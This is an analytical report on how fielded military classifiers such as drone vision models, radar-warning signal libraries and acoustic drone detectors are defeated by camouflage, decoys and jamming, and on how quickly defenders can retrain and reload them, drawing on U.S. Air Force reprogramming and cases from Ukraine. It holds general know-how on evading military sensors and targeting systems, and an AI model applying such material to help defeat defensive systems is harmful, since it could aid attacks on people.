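# Retraining speed versus opponent adaptation in fielded military classifiers

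## What a fielded military classifier is and why it stops working

A classifier is software that assigns a measurement to one of a fixed set of categories. Armed forces use classifiers to sort what their sensors pick up. For example, a classifier might label a camera image as a tank, truck or empty field, match a burst of radio energy to a type of radar, or identify an approaching aircraft as an armed drone or a decoy. A fielded classifier is one that troops rely on in operations. Some are neural networks, which are models that derive their rules from examples, and others are libraries of known signals that analysts compile. Both kinds go out of date because the conditions that sensors observe change and because opponents have good reason to cause classification errors.

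The defender is the side that owns the classifier, and the opponent is the side that tries to make it fail. These terms apply even when the classifier is part of an attacking weapon. If a strike drone carries a model that recognises tanks, the drone's owner is the defender and the tank crew is the opponent. A countermeasure is any change in the opponent's equipment, signals or behaviour that lowers the classifier's performance.

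### Cameras, radar receivers and air defence

A vision model on a drone finds objects in an image and names them, a task the military calls automatic target detection and recognition. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available models on footage that a European consortium had filmed in France and Norway, including T-72 tanks, howitzers and civilian cars. The models only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", far less than a weapon would need. Even so, the best model scored just under 30 out of 100 on average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its finds are right. The researchers concluded that training on military images remains crucial. Part of the difficulty is that targets take up so little of the image.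 In the image collection behind *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), which treats metal and plastic tanks as separate categories, a typical target fills 0.02 to 0.03 percent of a polarised image.

Signal libraries are an older kind of military classifier. A combat aircraft carries a receiver that warns the crew about hostile radars. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023) calls the traditional method "a memory game". The receiver scans known frequency bands for bursts of power, reduces each burst to a few numbers, such as its average frequency, pulse repetition rate and pulse length, and compares them with a stored list of known radars. A clear match identifies the radar, while signals with a partial match or no match go to analysts. The list and the planned response to each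 threat make up the mission data file, which ground crews load before flight. The U.S. Air Force manual that governs these files, *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), also requires data on friendly, neutral and commercial transmitters, because a receiver with data only on hostile radars cannot rule the others out.

Air defenders need to know which incoming drones carry warheads. Russia sends Gerbera drones alongside its armed Geran-2s, which derive from the Iranian Shahed-136. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) explains that the Gerbera looks like the Geran-2 but is made of cheap materials, and that Russia often uses it to make Ukraine spend costly air-defence resources. Radar, cameras and microphones can all help identify the armed drones. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026),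 a short lessons-learned note from NSATU, NATO's assistance command for Ukraine, describes microphone networks that use AI to distinguish drone engines from background noise, and lists physical decoys among their weaknesses.

### Training, labels and two ways to be wrong

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, define a classifier as a function *c* that takes an observation *v* and returns 1 for "attack" or 0 for "no attack". The definition is simple, and the difficulty is in choosing *c*.

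To train a neural network, engineers assemble examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and let an algorithm adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. Somebody has to supply those labels, and military examples are scarce. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, had 24 training images for each of 15 vehicle types.

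A trained model can fail by missing a real target or by raising a false alarm. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, a study of drone detection by sound, gives the standard definitions:

- the detection rate is the probability that the system reports a drone when there is one, P(report | drone)
- the false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a drone when there is none, P(report | no drone)

A model produces a score, and its owner sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more drones but also flags more passing trucks. The simpler of Shulman's two models caught 72.3% of one-second drone clips at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 87.5% at 5% and 92.4% at 10%. A neural network caught 93.8% at the 1% rate. Even 1% is a lot in the field, because software that scored every second of a microphone's audio would produce 864 false alarms in a drone-free day.

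The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, assign a loss to every missed attack, a gain to every detected one and a penalty to every false alarm. For an air-defence battery, a false alarm is an interceptor fired at a decoy, and for a strike drone it could be an attack on a civilian truck.

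Shulman also shows how easily a test can overstate a model's performance. The study's public recordings are short clips cut from longer sessions. When clips from one session appear in both the training and the test data, the simpler model's detection rate at 5% false alarms appears to be 93.7%. Keeping all clips from a session in the same set lowers it to 87.5%. A test score measures performance only on data that resemble the test data, and there is no guarantee that battlefield data will.

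### Drift and evasion

Some of the mismatch arises without any action by the opponent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simple example, a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Changes in season and terrain also cause it. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) simulated drone flights through city scenes and rendered the same frames again with autumn leaves, bare trees, rain, fog and snow. They kept the camera position and flight path fixed, so any change in a detector's performance between paired frames has to come from the season or the weather. Adding these images to the training data reduced both missed drones and false alarms on real footage. This fix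 seems likely to last, because next winter will look much like this one.

An opponent may also try to make the model fail. Stein and colleagues trained a detector on vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on photographs of the same vehicle types under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering. The detector's mean average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Among the camouflage types, precision was lowest with branches (54.1) and highest with the multi-spectral covering (75.4), but the comparison is rough because the researchers could find pictures of that covering for only four of the seven vehicle types. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was usually still easy to see, and the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. The crews were presumably not trying to defeat this particular detector.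 An opponent who could see when it failed and adjust the camouflage in response might reduce its precision further.

Decoys cause a problem that more training may not fix. A radar return that once meant an armed drone might now come from either an armed drone or a decoy. Statisticians call this concept shift, a change in the right answer for the same input. Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*, a summary of Associated Press reporting, describes silver-painted foam balls that enlarge a decoy's radar return, and states flatly that radar cannot distinguish the armed drones from the empty ones. If that is right, retraining on the same radar data will not separate them, and the defender needs another sensor or some other clue.

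The practical difference between drift and evasion is that an opponent reacts when the classifier is repaired. Dritsoula and colleagues model this by drawing ordinary data from a fixed random process and letting the attacker choose attack data with the classifier in mind. They also stress that the attacker has to balance staying undetected against keeping the attack effective. For example, a tank covered in enough branches to hide it from any camera may not be able to turn its turret.

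When detections drop, the defender may not be able to tell at first whether the environment changed or the opponent adapted. The cause could be mud, fog or netting. The U.S. Air Force manual lists new threats, changed signals from known threats and changes in the operating environment as separate reasons to request an update, but all of these requests use the same form.

### The two loops

Suppose a vision model on strike drones works well until tank crews start hanging nets over their vehicles. The defender can't respond until somebody notices the problem. In electronic warfare, where updating a library is called reprogramming, aircrew report problems after missions, and software flags any signal whose measurements fall outside the limits in the database. A drone unit may have only informal complaints from its operators. A model that can decline to answer could help. Rabie, Panagamuwa and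 Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, let a neural network for radar pulses withhold uncertain answers, which raised its success on the answers it did give by up to 46% in very heavy noise. But that experiment varied noise, and withholding uncertain answers would not catch a countermeasure that produces confident wrong ones.

Next the defender collects images of netted vehicles, and people label them. For radar signals, the equivalent step is for intelligence analysts to judge whether the odd measurement is a real capability of the hostile system. The defender then retrains the network, but training on new examples can make it perform worse on old ones, an effect engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Rabie and colleagues aimed to prevent this by reserving part of the network for each new batch. Retraining doesn't always cause forgetting, however. Stein and colleagues retrained their detector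 on existing photographs to which an image-editing model had added artificial camouflage, and its score on bare vehicles held steady. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, which recovers a little under half of the loss.

The defender still has to test the new model on both old and new targets, distribute it, and load it onto every drone or aircraft that needs it. The opponent's nets keep working until the new model is loaded.

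The opponent's loop is shorter. A crew sees which vehicles survive, guesses why, and tries something. If the vehicles keep surviving, other crews hear about it. The crew doesn't need a copy of the model, a labelled dataset or a test range. Its guess can even be wrong, because nets that defeat the classifier still work if the crew put them up for some other purpose. But this method can just as easily spread measures that don't work, since a vehicle may also survive because the drone's battery died.

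Some opponents deliberately look for changes that work. One way is to probe, which means taking an action mainly to find out how the other side responds. The decoys described in the Ukrinform summary come close to this. They carry live cameras and send back the location of Ukrainian air defences before going down. Other changes exploit what the defender already believes. Shahed drones with real R-60 air-to-air missiles first appeared in late 2025, and Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia has since begun to fit mock-ups. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, the aim is to frighten off aircraft and attract interceptor crews, who will all want to destroy such an "important" target. He added that Ukraine now has to find a way to tell the fakes from the real missiles.

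### Who finds out, and when

The opponent gets better information about a classifier's misses than the classifier's owner does. A tank crew that drives past a drone and survives knows it immediately, while the drone's owner may never learn that a tank was there.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) distinguishes between data streams whose labels arrive immediately, after a delay, or never. In bank fraud, the paper's main subject, fraudulent payments come to light quickly. When a military classifier misses a tank, nobody reports the error, so the correct label may never arrive.

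Missing labels do more harm than late ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that measured performance is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the model's output and the true answer, but biased if the model's output determines which cases anyone checks. In an invented example, 100 vehicles pass one week and the model flags 90. The next week 100 vehicles pass under nets and it flags 55. Operators check every flagged object and nothing else, and find a real vehicle each time, so the model's measured accuracy is 100% in both weeks. Only the number of flags drops, and it would also have dropped if fewer vehicles had come. Automatic drift alarms can miss the same problem because they compute their statistics only on verified cases.

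A defender can recover some of this information by auditing, which means having people review a random sample of the footage in which the model found nothing. This takes analysts' time, and most of the sample will show only empty fields.

In air defence, the imbalance can favour the defender. A missed armed drone explodes, so the defender learns of the error within minutes, and a decoy that interceptors bring down leaves wreckage to examine. The opponent launches from far away and may struggle to see what happened, which would explain the cameras. The imbalance is probably worst for models that search for targets on the ground.

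### Two clocks

Two intervals describe how fast each side responds. Adaptation time starts when a model or weapon is fielded and ends when the opponent first uses an effective countermeasure. Update latency starts at that first use and ends when a corrected model is running on the defender's systems.

Update latency starts when a countermeasure first works, so it includes the time before the defender notices. Suppose a model enters service on day 0 and crews first defeat it with nets on day 30. Operators realise something is wrong on day 50, and a corrected model is on the drones by day 80. The adaptation time is 30 days. The update latency is 50 days, made up of 20 days before operators noticed the problem and 30 days of engineering. A defender who measures only the engineering time will underestimate the latency.

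On day 80 the opponent starts adapting again. Neither side has a final move, so the question of who moves last is really about whose latest change is in force on a typical day, the opponent's countermeasure or the defender's answer to it. Whether shortening the update latency shifts this in the defender's favor depends partly on whether the opponent's adaptation time stays the same when updates come faster.

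## Where the defender's time goes between a new threat and a loaded update

Take the defender whose strike drones missed netted vehicles for 50 days, 20 of them before operators noticed the problem. To shorten the 50 days, the defender needs a finer breakdown, because update latency is a sum:

latency = detection + transfer + analysis and labelling + retraining + testing + distribution + loading

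With invented numbers, the 50 days might divide up like this. The third column gives the equivalent work on an aircraft's signal library.

| Stage | Vision model on a strike drone | Signal library on a combat aircraft | Days for the vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operators notice that hits have dropped | A receiver records a signal it can't match, or a crew reports a fault | 20 |
| Transfer | Footage goes to the developer | Recordings go to a reprogramming centre | 2 |
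| Analysis and labelling | People find and mark the netted vehicles | Analysts work out which radar sent the signal | 12 |
| Retraining | An algorithm adjusts the network | Engineers rewrite entries and planned responses | 1 |
| Testing | Engineers try the model on old and new targets | Engineers run the file on laboratory equipment and sometimes in flight | 6 |
| Distribution | The developer sends the model to units | The centre posts the file on a classified network | 2 |
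| Loading | Crews install it on each drone | Maintenance crews install it on each aircraft | 7 |

If better hardware cut retraining from a day to a few minutes, the latency would fall from 50 days to 49. Halving the detection time would save ten days. If a stage takes up a share *p* of the total latency *L* and becomes *k* times faster, the new total is *L* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*). Retraining has *p* = 0.02 here, so even instant retraining would save only 2%. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole program.

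If every other stage became ten times faster, the single day of retraining would go from 2% of the latency to 17%. Adding up the stages also assumes that each one waits for the one before it, but stages can overlap. Under the U.S. Air Force manual on reprogramming, engineers are supposed to start on a fix before intelligence analysts have confirmed that a radar changed.

### How far a signal library resembles a trained model

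The U.S. Air Force's work on mission data files is the longest documented record of updating a fielded military classifier. Some of that experience should apply to neural networks almost unchanged, because radar parameters and network weights both require fresh recordings from the field and are both stored in files that somebody has to send to a unit and install.

The middle stages differ more. Engineers can add an entry for a new radar to the library without changing the others, as long as it doesn't overlap with them. Retraining a network changes weights that all its categories share, so the defender has more to recheck. But the library probably needs more skilled labour per update, because engineers write the entries by hand and plan how the aircraft should respond to each threat.

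Detection is often easier with a library, since an unfamiliar signal produces a poor match or none at all. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, describes an F-35 that picked up a Russian SA-20 air-defence system but failed to identify it while patrolling NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Intelligence had already placed an SA-20 there, and Col. Craig Andrle, who then led the fighter wing, suspected that its radar was using a mode reserved for war. The jet flagged the signal, and ground staff updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft. An ordinary neural network might well have assigned the signal to the nearest category in its training data, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. The crew also had the right label before the analysis began, which a defender can't count on.

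### From quarterly files to a three-hour goal

During the Cold War an update took weeks or months, according to DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024), because the recorded signal had to travel to a laboratory and the fix had to travel back. Peacetime habits kept the cycle slow long after that, with the Air Force updating its F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers once a quarter. On that schedule, if a radar changes on a random day, the defender waits about six weeks on average for the next release, even if the analysis takes an afternoon.

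In 2021 the Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, based at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, partly to speed up such updates. The wing reprograms more than 70 systems, including every F-35 in the world, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript *A Fireside Chat with Col. Joshua Koslov, 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing Commander* (2023). In September 2023 Koslov announced a "moonshot" goal of sending updates to units around the world within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) describes the steps. The front-line unit would send its data to the wing, people and algorithms would work out a response, and engineers would build new mission data files in the formats that different aircraft need. Koslov meant this only for the most dangerous threats.

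Nine months later Koslov said the wing was close to the goal for most of its systems. C4ISRNET, which hosted the event, reported that more than half of the 70 systems were at or below three hours, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* quotes him as saying "near or underneath the deadline", which is weaker. He was speaking after Rapid Raven, the wing's first internal exercise, and he credited most of the gain to better tactics and procedures. That seems plausible, since an organisation used to quarterly releases probably had many delays it could remove without new technology.

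These times are also measured from different starting points. The 2023 goal started at the pilot's detection, so it included the time to send the data home. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* interprets the 2024 figure as starting when the wing receives intelligence on the threat, which leaves out the transfer. The U.S. Air Force manual sets goals of 24 hours to release an emergency change in combat and 72 hours for an urgent change to reach flying units, both measured from when someone validates that a change is needed. None of these figures includes the time before anyone notices a countermeasure, so all of them understate the update latency.

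The time for a single update also doesn't measure how long updates take when many are needed at once. If an opponent switched twenty radars to new modes on the same night, the same engineers would have to work through a queue, and the last updates could take far longer than three hours. In April 2023 the wing had more than 200 military and more than 200 civilian vacancies, according to Koslov's talk.

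The public figures since then are vaguer. Col. Larry Fenner, who took over the wing in July 2024, told DefenseScoop that he wouldn't set a target number because people would relax once they reached it. A year later, he said the wing had halved the time for waveform reprogramming in some cases, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). But those waveforms are signals for disrupting the opponent's systems, so the improvement isn't a measure of how quickly aircraft can be updated to identify a new radar. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) gives the most recent overall description, saying that the process can take months for older aircraft and only hours for a growing number of systems. The older aircraft are slow partly because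 their decades-old electronics have their own software and data formats, each of which needs custom work.

### Getting the data off the aircraft

Koslov's main worry about the three-hour goal in 2023 was data transfer. He expected terabytes of recordings and said there was no way to move them from the front that fast. Sending one terabyte in an hour takes a steady 2.2 gigabits per second, and at 10 megabits per second the transfer would take more than nine days. In a war, the opponent would also be jamming or attacking the links.

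Security rules can add to the delay. Col. Gary Brock of Army Cyber Command complained in 2024 about the "inordinate amount of time" his side spent moving data between classification levels, according to Breaking Defense. Smith's *350th SWW assesses EW integration, data at Bamboo Eagle 25-1* describes how the 350th worked on this problem at a 2025 exercise. Its engineers collected recordings from several kinds of aircraft, in different formats and at different classification levels. They then converted the recordings to a common format and analysed them in one place. Besides saving time, this should help with labelling, because a signal that is unclear in one aircraft's recording may be clearer in another's.

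The best demonstration of a short loop used an E-3G, a surveillance aircraft that watches for threats to other aircraft. Henley, in *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes*, reports that an E-3G flying over central Texas recorded signals and sent them by satellite to a squadron at Eglin. Within an hour the squadron had analysed the data, corrected the deficiencies it found and sent back a new file for the crew to load during the same flight. Much of the time saved came from not having to land, whereas the normal F-35 process at the end of 2024 still sent recordings to the reprogramming centres only after the aircraft landed. The E-3G test involved one aircraft with a working satellite link over friendly territory, so it shows how fast the people and software can work when data transfer isn't the bottleneck.

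A defender could avoid the transfer with cognitive electronic warfare, in which the aircraft itself would detect an unknown signal, analyse it and update its own software. In April 2023 Koslov thought this was at least seven years away, but by June 2024 he was saying a few years. Breaking Defense reported at the time that retraining took more computing power than a pod under a wing can hold, and that one aircraft may not record enough examples of a new signal to learn from. Faster chips would help with the computing, but aircraft would still need to share data to get enough examples.

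### Labelling and retraining for the F-35

Much of the work of updating F-35 files is analysis. After a flight, engineers in the United States go through the recordings, identify what has changed and judge whether the change is big enough to justify a new file. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* reports that software to automate this search for unusual signals was at the top of Fenner's list at a trade show in late 2024. He had seen promising tools, but none had convinced him. The wing can only recommend a purchase, because other parts of the Air Force do the buying.

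According to a Navy press release cited in the same article, the squadron responsible for the Marine Corps' F-35 files had "cut days" from its work and halved the production timeline. If the half it cut had taken days, the remaining half did too, so production alone still took much longer than three hours. The squadron may be quicker with an emergency change than with a standard file.

In February, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced an F-35 test that used automated labelling. On a flight from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, a trained model running on the jet's computers helped identify ambiguous emitters (sources of radio signals, such as radars). Afterwards, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model on them within minutes, and loaded it for the next flight. The pilot saw the model's identifications alongside those of the existing system, so for now the model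 supplements the signal library.

This is strong evidence that retraining need not delay an update. Trevithick points out that nobody has said how long the full loop took, from getting the data to putting the new model on the aircraft. The labelling may also have been easier than it would be in a war. Engineers at an American test site can presumably find out what each emitter is. Over hostile territory, a tool can quickly group similar unknown signals, but somebody still has to establish that they come from an SA-20 and not, say, a new civilian radar. If that takes intelligence analysts two days, cutting the retraining from an hour to five minutes barely shortens the update.

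Testing is harder to speed up without taking on risk. Aronson, in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, describes a matrix the wing has tried out, which commanders can use to see how much risk they accept by fielding a file after a shorter review. Distribution has improved more clearly in some cases. For example, Lockheed Martin has sent software updates over the air to Aegis combat systems on Navy ships in the Red Sea to help them counter drones and missiles.

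### The update that nobody loaded

At Red Flag, a large U.S. air combat exercise, a unit of older fighters flew against a simulated threat that was missing from its mission data files, and several of its aircraft were "shot down". An intelligence cell on the ground gathered the data and sent it to Eglin, where specialists produced a corrected file in time for the unit's next mission. But the unit didn't know it had an update, so it flew the next day with the old file and lost to the same threat again. When the fighters came back, the wing's staff told the unit about the new file. The unit loaded it, and the fighters survived the following day.

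Koslov told this story to reporters in 2023 and, according to Breaking Defense, blamed the force's unfamiliarity with the process. In his talk that April, he had described a Red Flag drill that may be the same one. Technicians in that drill first checked the aircraft's electronic warfare systems and confirmed that the existing files had loaded correctly, which ruled out an installation fault and suggested that the problem was in the data.

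The specialists did their work correctly within about a day, but the update latency was still about two days. Even if they had built the file in ten minutes, the unit would have lost just as many aircraft on the second day.

The official process allows the same thing to happen again. Headquarters sends units an implementation message when a file is ready, and the U.S. Air Force manual describes that message as "authorization, not direction". At the 51st Fighter Wing in South Korea, maintenance crews then wait for a local commander's approval. Units report back within 72 hours of installation, which is fine for a quarterly file. With a three-hour update, the engineers could believe for days that a fix was in use when it was still on a server. The manual does call for direct verbal contact about critical messages, and it requires units to act immediately in an emergency.

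Routine changes go much more slowly. The 51st Fighter Wing's March 2026 supplement to the manual allows 120 days after a routine change is posted for all affected aircraft to receive it. This is reasonable for small corrections, because loading competes with training and maintenance. But the "routine" label can affect the delay more than anything the engineers do. If analysts underrate a change at the start, it could spend four months in the last stage.

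Before the new file arrives, the reprogramming centre sends units a message that explains how the threat has changed and recommends interim tactics, such as using the equipment differently. The message can reach pilots well ahead of the file because it needs no retraining or loading. Sometimes it will be the only response, since the manual lists changing tactics, or doing nothing, as alternatives to reprogramming.

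### Programmers inside the unit

Putting programmers next to the system's users is the most direct way to shorten transfer, distribution and loading. Some evidence that this helps comes from Ukraine. In *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee, Patt (2024) reports that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had about 50% "efficiency", while units that relied on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20%.

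This is a large gap, but it's hard to interpret. Patt doesn't define efficiency, which could mean the share of drones that hit a target or the share that completed a mission of any kind. The testimony gives no number of units, dates or method, and attributes its examples from the war to Jack Watling, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London. Units with their own programmers may also have had better pilots, more money or more cooperative suppliers, any of which would raise their results without any software changes. The figures also cover drone software in general. Changing a radio's settings to escape jamming is a much smaller job than relabelling footage and retraining a vision model, so the advantage might be smaller for classifiers. Judging by these figures, local programming probably helps, but by an unknown amount.

 

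Local programming also has a drawback, because a fix that one unit writes may stay in that unit. Koslov gave this as a reason to keep the work at Eglin. He told C4ISRNET that a new capability is little use in "one pocket" and has to reach the whole force. He also thought it a bad idea to station scarce specialists on remote Pacific islands. But two months into the job, Fenner told DefenseScoop that he was reconsidering whether all the reprogrammers should stay at fixed sites in the United States. He said the wing might need people elsewhere to keep data flowing, because without it the wing can't update the forces in the field.

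## How fast opponents adapt: the figures from Ukraine and what they measure

A defender who needs 50 days to correct a model is in far more trouble if opponents adapt within two weeks than if they need six months. Published estimates from the war in Ukraine support either assumption. They mostly concern radios, guided munitions and drones in general, and none measures how long an opponent took to defeat a trained classifier. The estimates also measure the time between different events, so it is risky to base an update schedule on any one of them.

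### What each figure times

Two of the best-known estimates come from Patt's testimony to the U.S. House subcommittee in March 2024. Patt wrote that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its peak for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and that users have to reprogram or replace a radio after about three months. Patt again credited Watling, of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), and showed no data. Patt was trying to persuade Congress to make military software easier to change, and short adaptation times support that case.

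Other estimates come from analysts and from people close to the front. David Axe, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports a range from Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organisation CNA. Defense.info's unsigned *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates how far Russia lags behind Ukrainian innovations. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, gives figures for how long new equipment stayed in service. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and engineers. The most recent Ukrainian statement is in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, which covers a September 2026 forum in Kyiv. The speakers there included military commanders and Maria Berlinska, who heads the Victory Drones project.

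| Who | Interval | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | About 2 weeks | A new weapon's peak, before countermeasures emerge | Credited to Watling, no data |
| Patt | About 3 months | A radio's life before users reprogram or replace it | Credited to Watling, no data |
| Bendett, in CEPA | 2 weeks to 3 months | Both sides' cycle for new drones and defences against them | Expert judgement, summer 2025 |
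| Defense.info | 3 to 6 months | Russian changes after a Ukrainian innovation | No stated method |
| The Strategist | 7 months in 2022, 4 to 6 weeks by early 2025 | Service life of new battlefield technology | Yearly figures for all equipment together |
| Molloy | "Weeks" | Innovation cycles in drone warfare | Interviews |
| Berlinska, in UNITED24 Media | Several months | Change in technology at the front | Remark at a forum |

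Only the two-week figure in the first row is clearly an adaptation time. The three-month figure for a radio runs until its users replace it, so it includes both the time Russia took to jam the radio and any time the Ukrainians kept using it half-jammed. The service-life figures are even harder to interpret. Equipment may have gone out of service sooner because Russia countered it sooner, or because Ukrainian workshops produced better versions sooner. In the second case, Russia's speed of adaptation might not have changed.

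The Defense.info article also says that Russian forces needed a month or more to counter Ukrainian innovations in early 2023 but as little as two or three days by 2024–2025. These figures and its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag could both be true if a jammer crew can retune in days while copying a new kind of drone takes months. But the article doesn't draw that distinction, so it could be cited to support an adaptation time anywhere from two days to six months.

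Molloy's study is the only one of these that describes its research method, and it supports the general impression of rapid change. Interviews are a good way to find out what changed and why, but they are less reliable for establishing dates. The phrase about weeks summarizes the period without giving a start and end point to check.

### Excalibur: six weeks or several months

The most famous case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Patt told Congress that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did after six weeks, because Russia had adapted its jamming.

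Ten months later, Watling and Sylvia (2025) repeated the two percentages in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, but without the six-week figure. They give a hit rate of 70% for the first deployment and 6% for August 2023, and attribute most of the early misses to misreported coordinates. The shell therefore worked nearly every time at first, and jamming later cut its hits by more than 90%.

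In May 2024, the Washington Post reported a slower decline, based on confidential Ukrainian assessments (the Sun Journal carries the full article). More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, and the rate fell below 10% over the next several months. Together with the August date from Watling and Sylvia, this implies that most of the decline took around half a year.

Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different areas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the front has six sectors and that Russia moves strong jammers into one new sector each month. In each sector, the hit rate drops from 70% to 6% within six weeks of the jammers' arrival. The average for the whole front would then take five months plus six weeks to reach 6%. An artillery officer in one sector would remember a collapse in six weeks, while a staff study in Kyiv would show a decline over about half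 a year. The six-week figure could also be a mistake introduced somewhere between Watling and the testimony, and no published data shows which explanation is right.

The low end of the range is also uncertain. The Ukrainian assessment counted only observed hits, and it cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells later on and that many landed unobserved. One hit in 17 observed shots is 6%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 30%. The assessment attributed the low rate to GPS jamming. However, according to the Sun Journal text, guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Something besides jamming, such as harder targets or worse observation, may have been lowering the results of all guided shells.

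### Other munitions, faster and slower

A more useful case is JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, because both sides' moves have approximate dates. Ukraine started using the bombs in February 2023. In March, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a Ukrainian spokesperson was still praising their accuracy, but a month later leaked American documents showed concern that jamming was making some miss. The Ukrainian assessments in the Sun Journal text also place the first drop in accuracy within weeks. In May the United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems that resisted jamming better. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and hit rates reached a low in July.

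This gives an adaptation time of several weeks, an update latency of roughly two months, and a second adaptation within about two months of the fix. Even so, more than 60% of the bombs hit for much of that year. A single "time to countermeasure" figure doesn't show that a weapon can still be worth using after a real and quick countermeasure.

Other weapons stayed effective for very different lengths of time. Ukraine's TB2 armed drones did well at the start of the invasion, but reported strikes dropped sharply in the fifth week. European Security and Defence's *The Search for Game-Changers in Ukraine* (2022) infers from this drop that Russia had by then shot most of them down. The evidence is indirect, because Ukraine also became more cautious about flying its remaining drones, which would reduce reported strikes too. The guided rockets fired by HIMARS launchers lost effectiveness more slowly.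 Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* relays figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave to RUSI researchers, in which nearly 70% of the rockets hit in 2022, around 30% in 2023–2024, and often about 8% in 2025.

Some weapons were still working when the data ended. Ukraine received the GBU-39, a small glide bomb, in November 2023, and the assessments that the Post obtained, which run to April 2024, put its success at nearly 90%. A weapon like this has no adaptation time yet, which statisticians call censoring, so it is left out of any list of adaptation times. This makes the average of the published times too short, just as a study of how long light bulbs last would give too short an average if it counted only the bulbs that had burned out. Ukrainian officials told the Post that they expected the weapons that still worked to lose effectiveness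 within a year, which is slower than most of the estimates in the table.

The sources also have reasons to emphasise failure. The Ukrainian officials were open about wanting attention for their problems. One of them called HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the war's second year, though the same article reports that Kyiv still considers its rockets effective. There are also fewer independent sources than the number of citations suggests. Patt's figures, the Excalibur percentages and the rocket figures all come from Watling or other RUSI researchers, and the TB2 article supports its inference with Watling's fieldwork.

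### Did Russia defeat Patriot in two months?

Ukraine's Patriot batteries are the closest of these cases to a fielded classifier. Their software predicts where an incoming ballistic missile will be, and the radar in the newer interceptors has to tell the missile from decoys. In autumn 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen sharply. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* puts the rate at about 37% in August and 6% in October. If changes to the missiles caused the whole drop, Russia found an effective countermeasure to Patriot and spread it through its missile force in about two months.

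There is decent evidence that the missiles changed. TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* describes a U.S. inspector general's report that cites the Defense Intelligence Agency as saying Russian missiles were changing trajectory and manoeuvring in flight. The Financial Times reported steeper final dives. Missile Matters considers this plausible and notes that Russia could make the change through flight software alone. A steeper dive is faster, which leaves the battery less time. The extra speed also allows harder turns, because the sideways force on a missile grows with ½ρv², where ρ is air density and v is speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the force. However, RUSI's *Iskander* points out that the PAC-3 interceptor has succeeded in tests against targets much faster than the Iskander, Russia's main ballistic missile. RUSI also considers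 better decoys, which would fit the talk of new software, but found no concrete evidence for them.

The flight changes were already in use by May 2025, when a Ukrainian Air Force spokesperson described manoeuvring missiles with radar decoys, and the American report covers April to June. Ukraine's best interception results of the year came after that. The earlier changes therefore can't by themselves explain a fall after August, and Russia would have had to make a further change that autumn.

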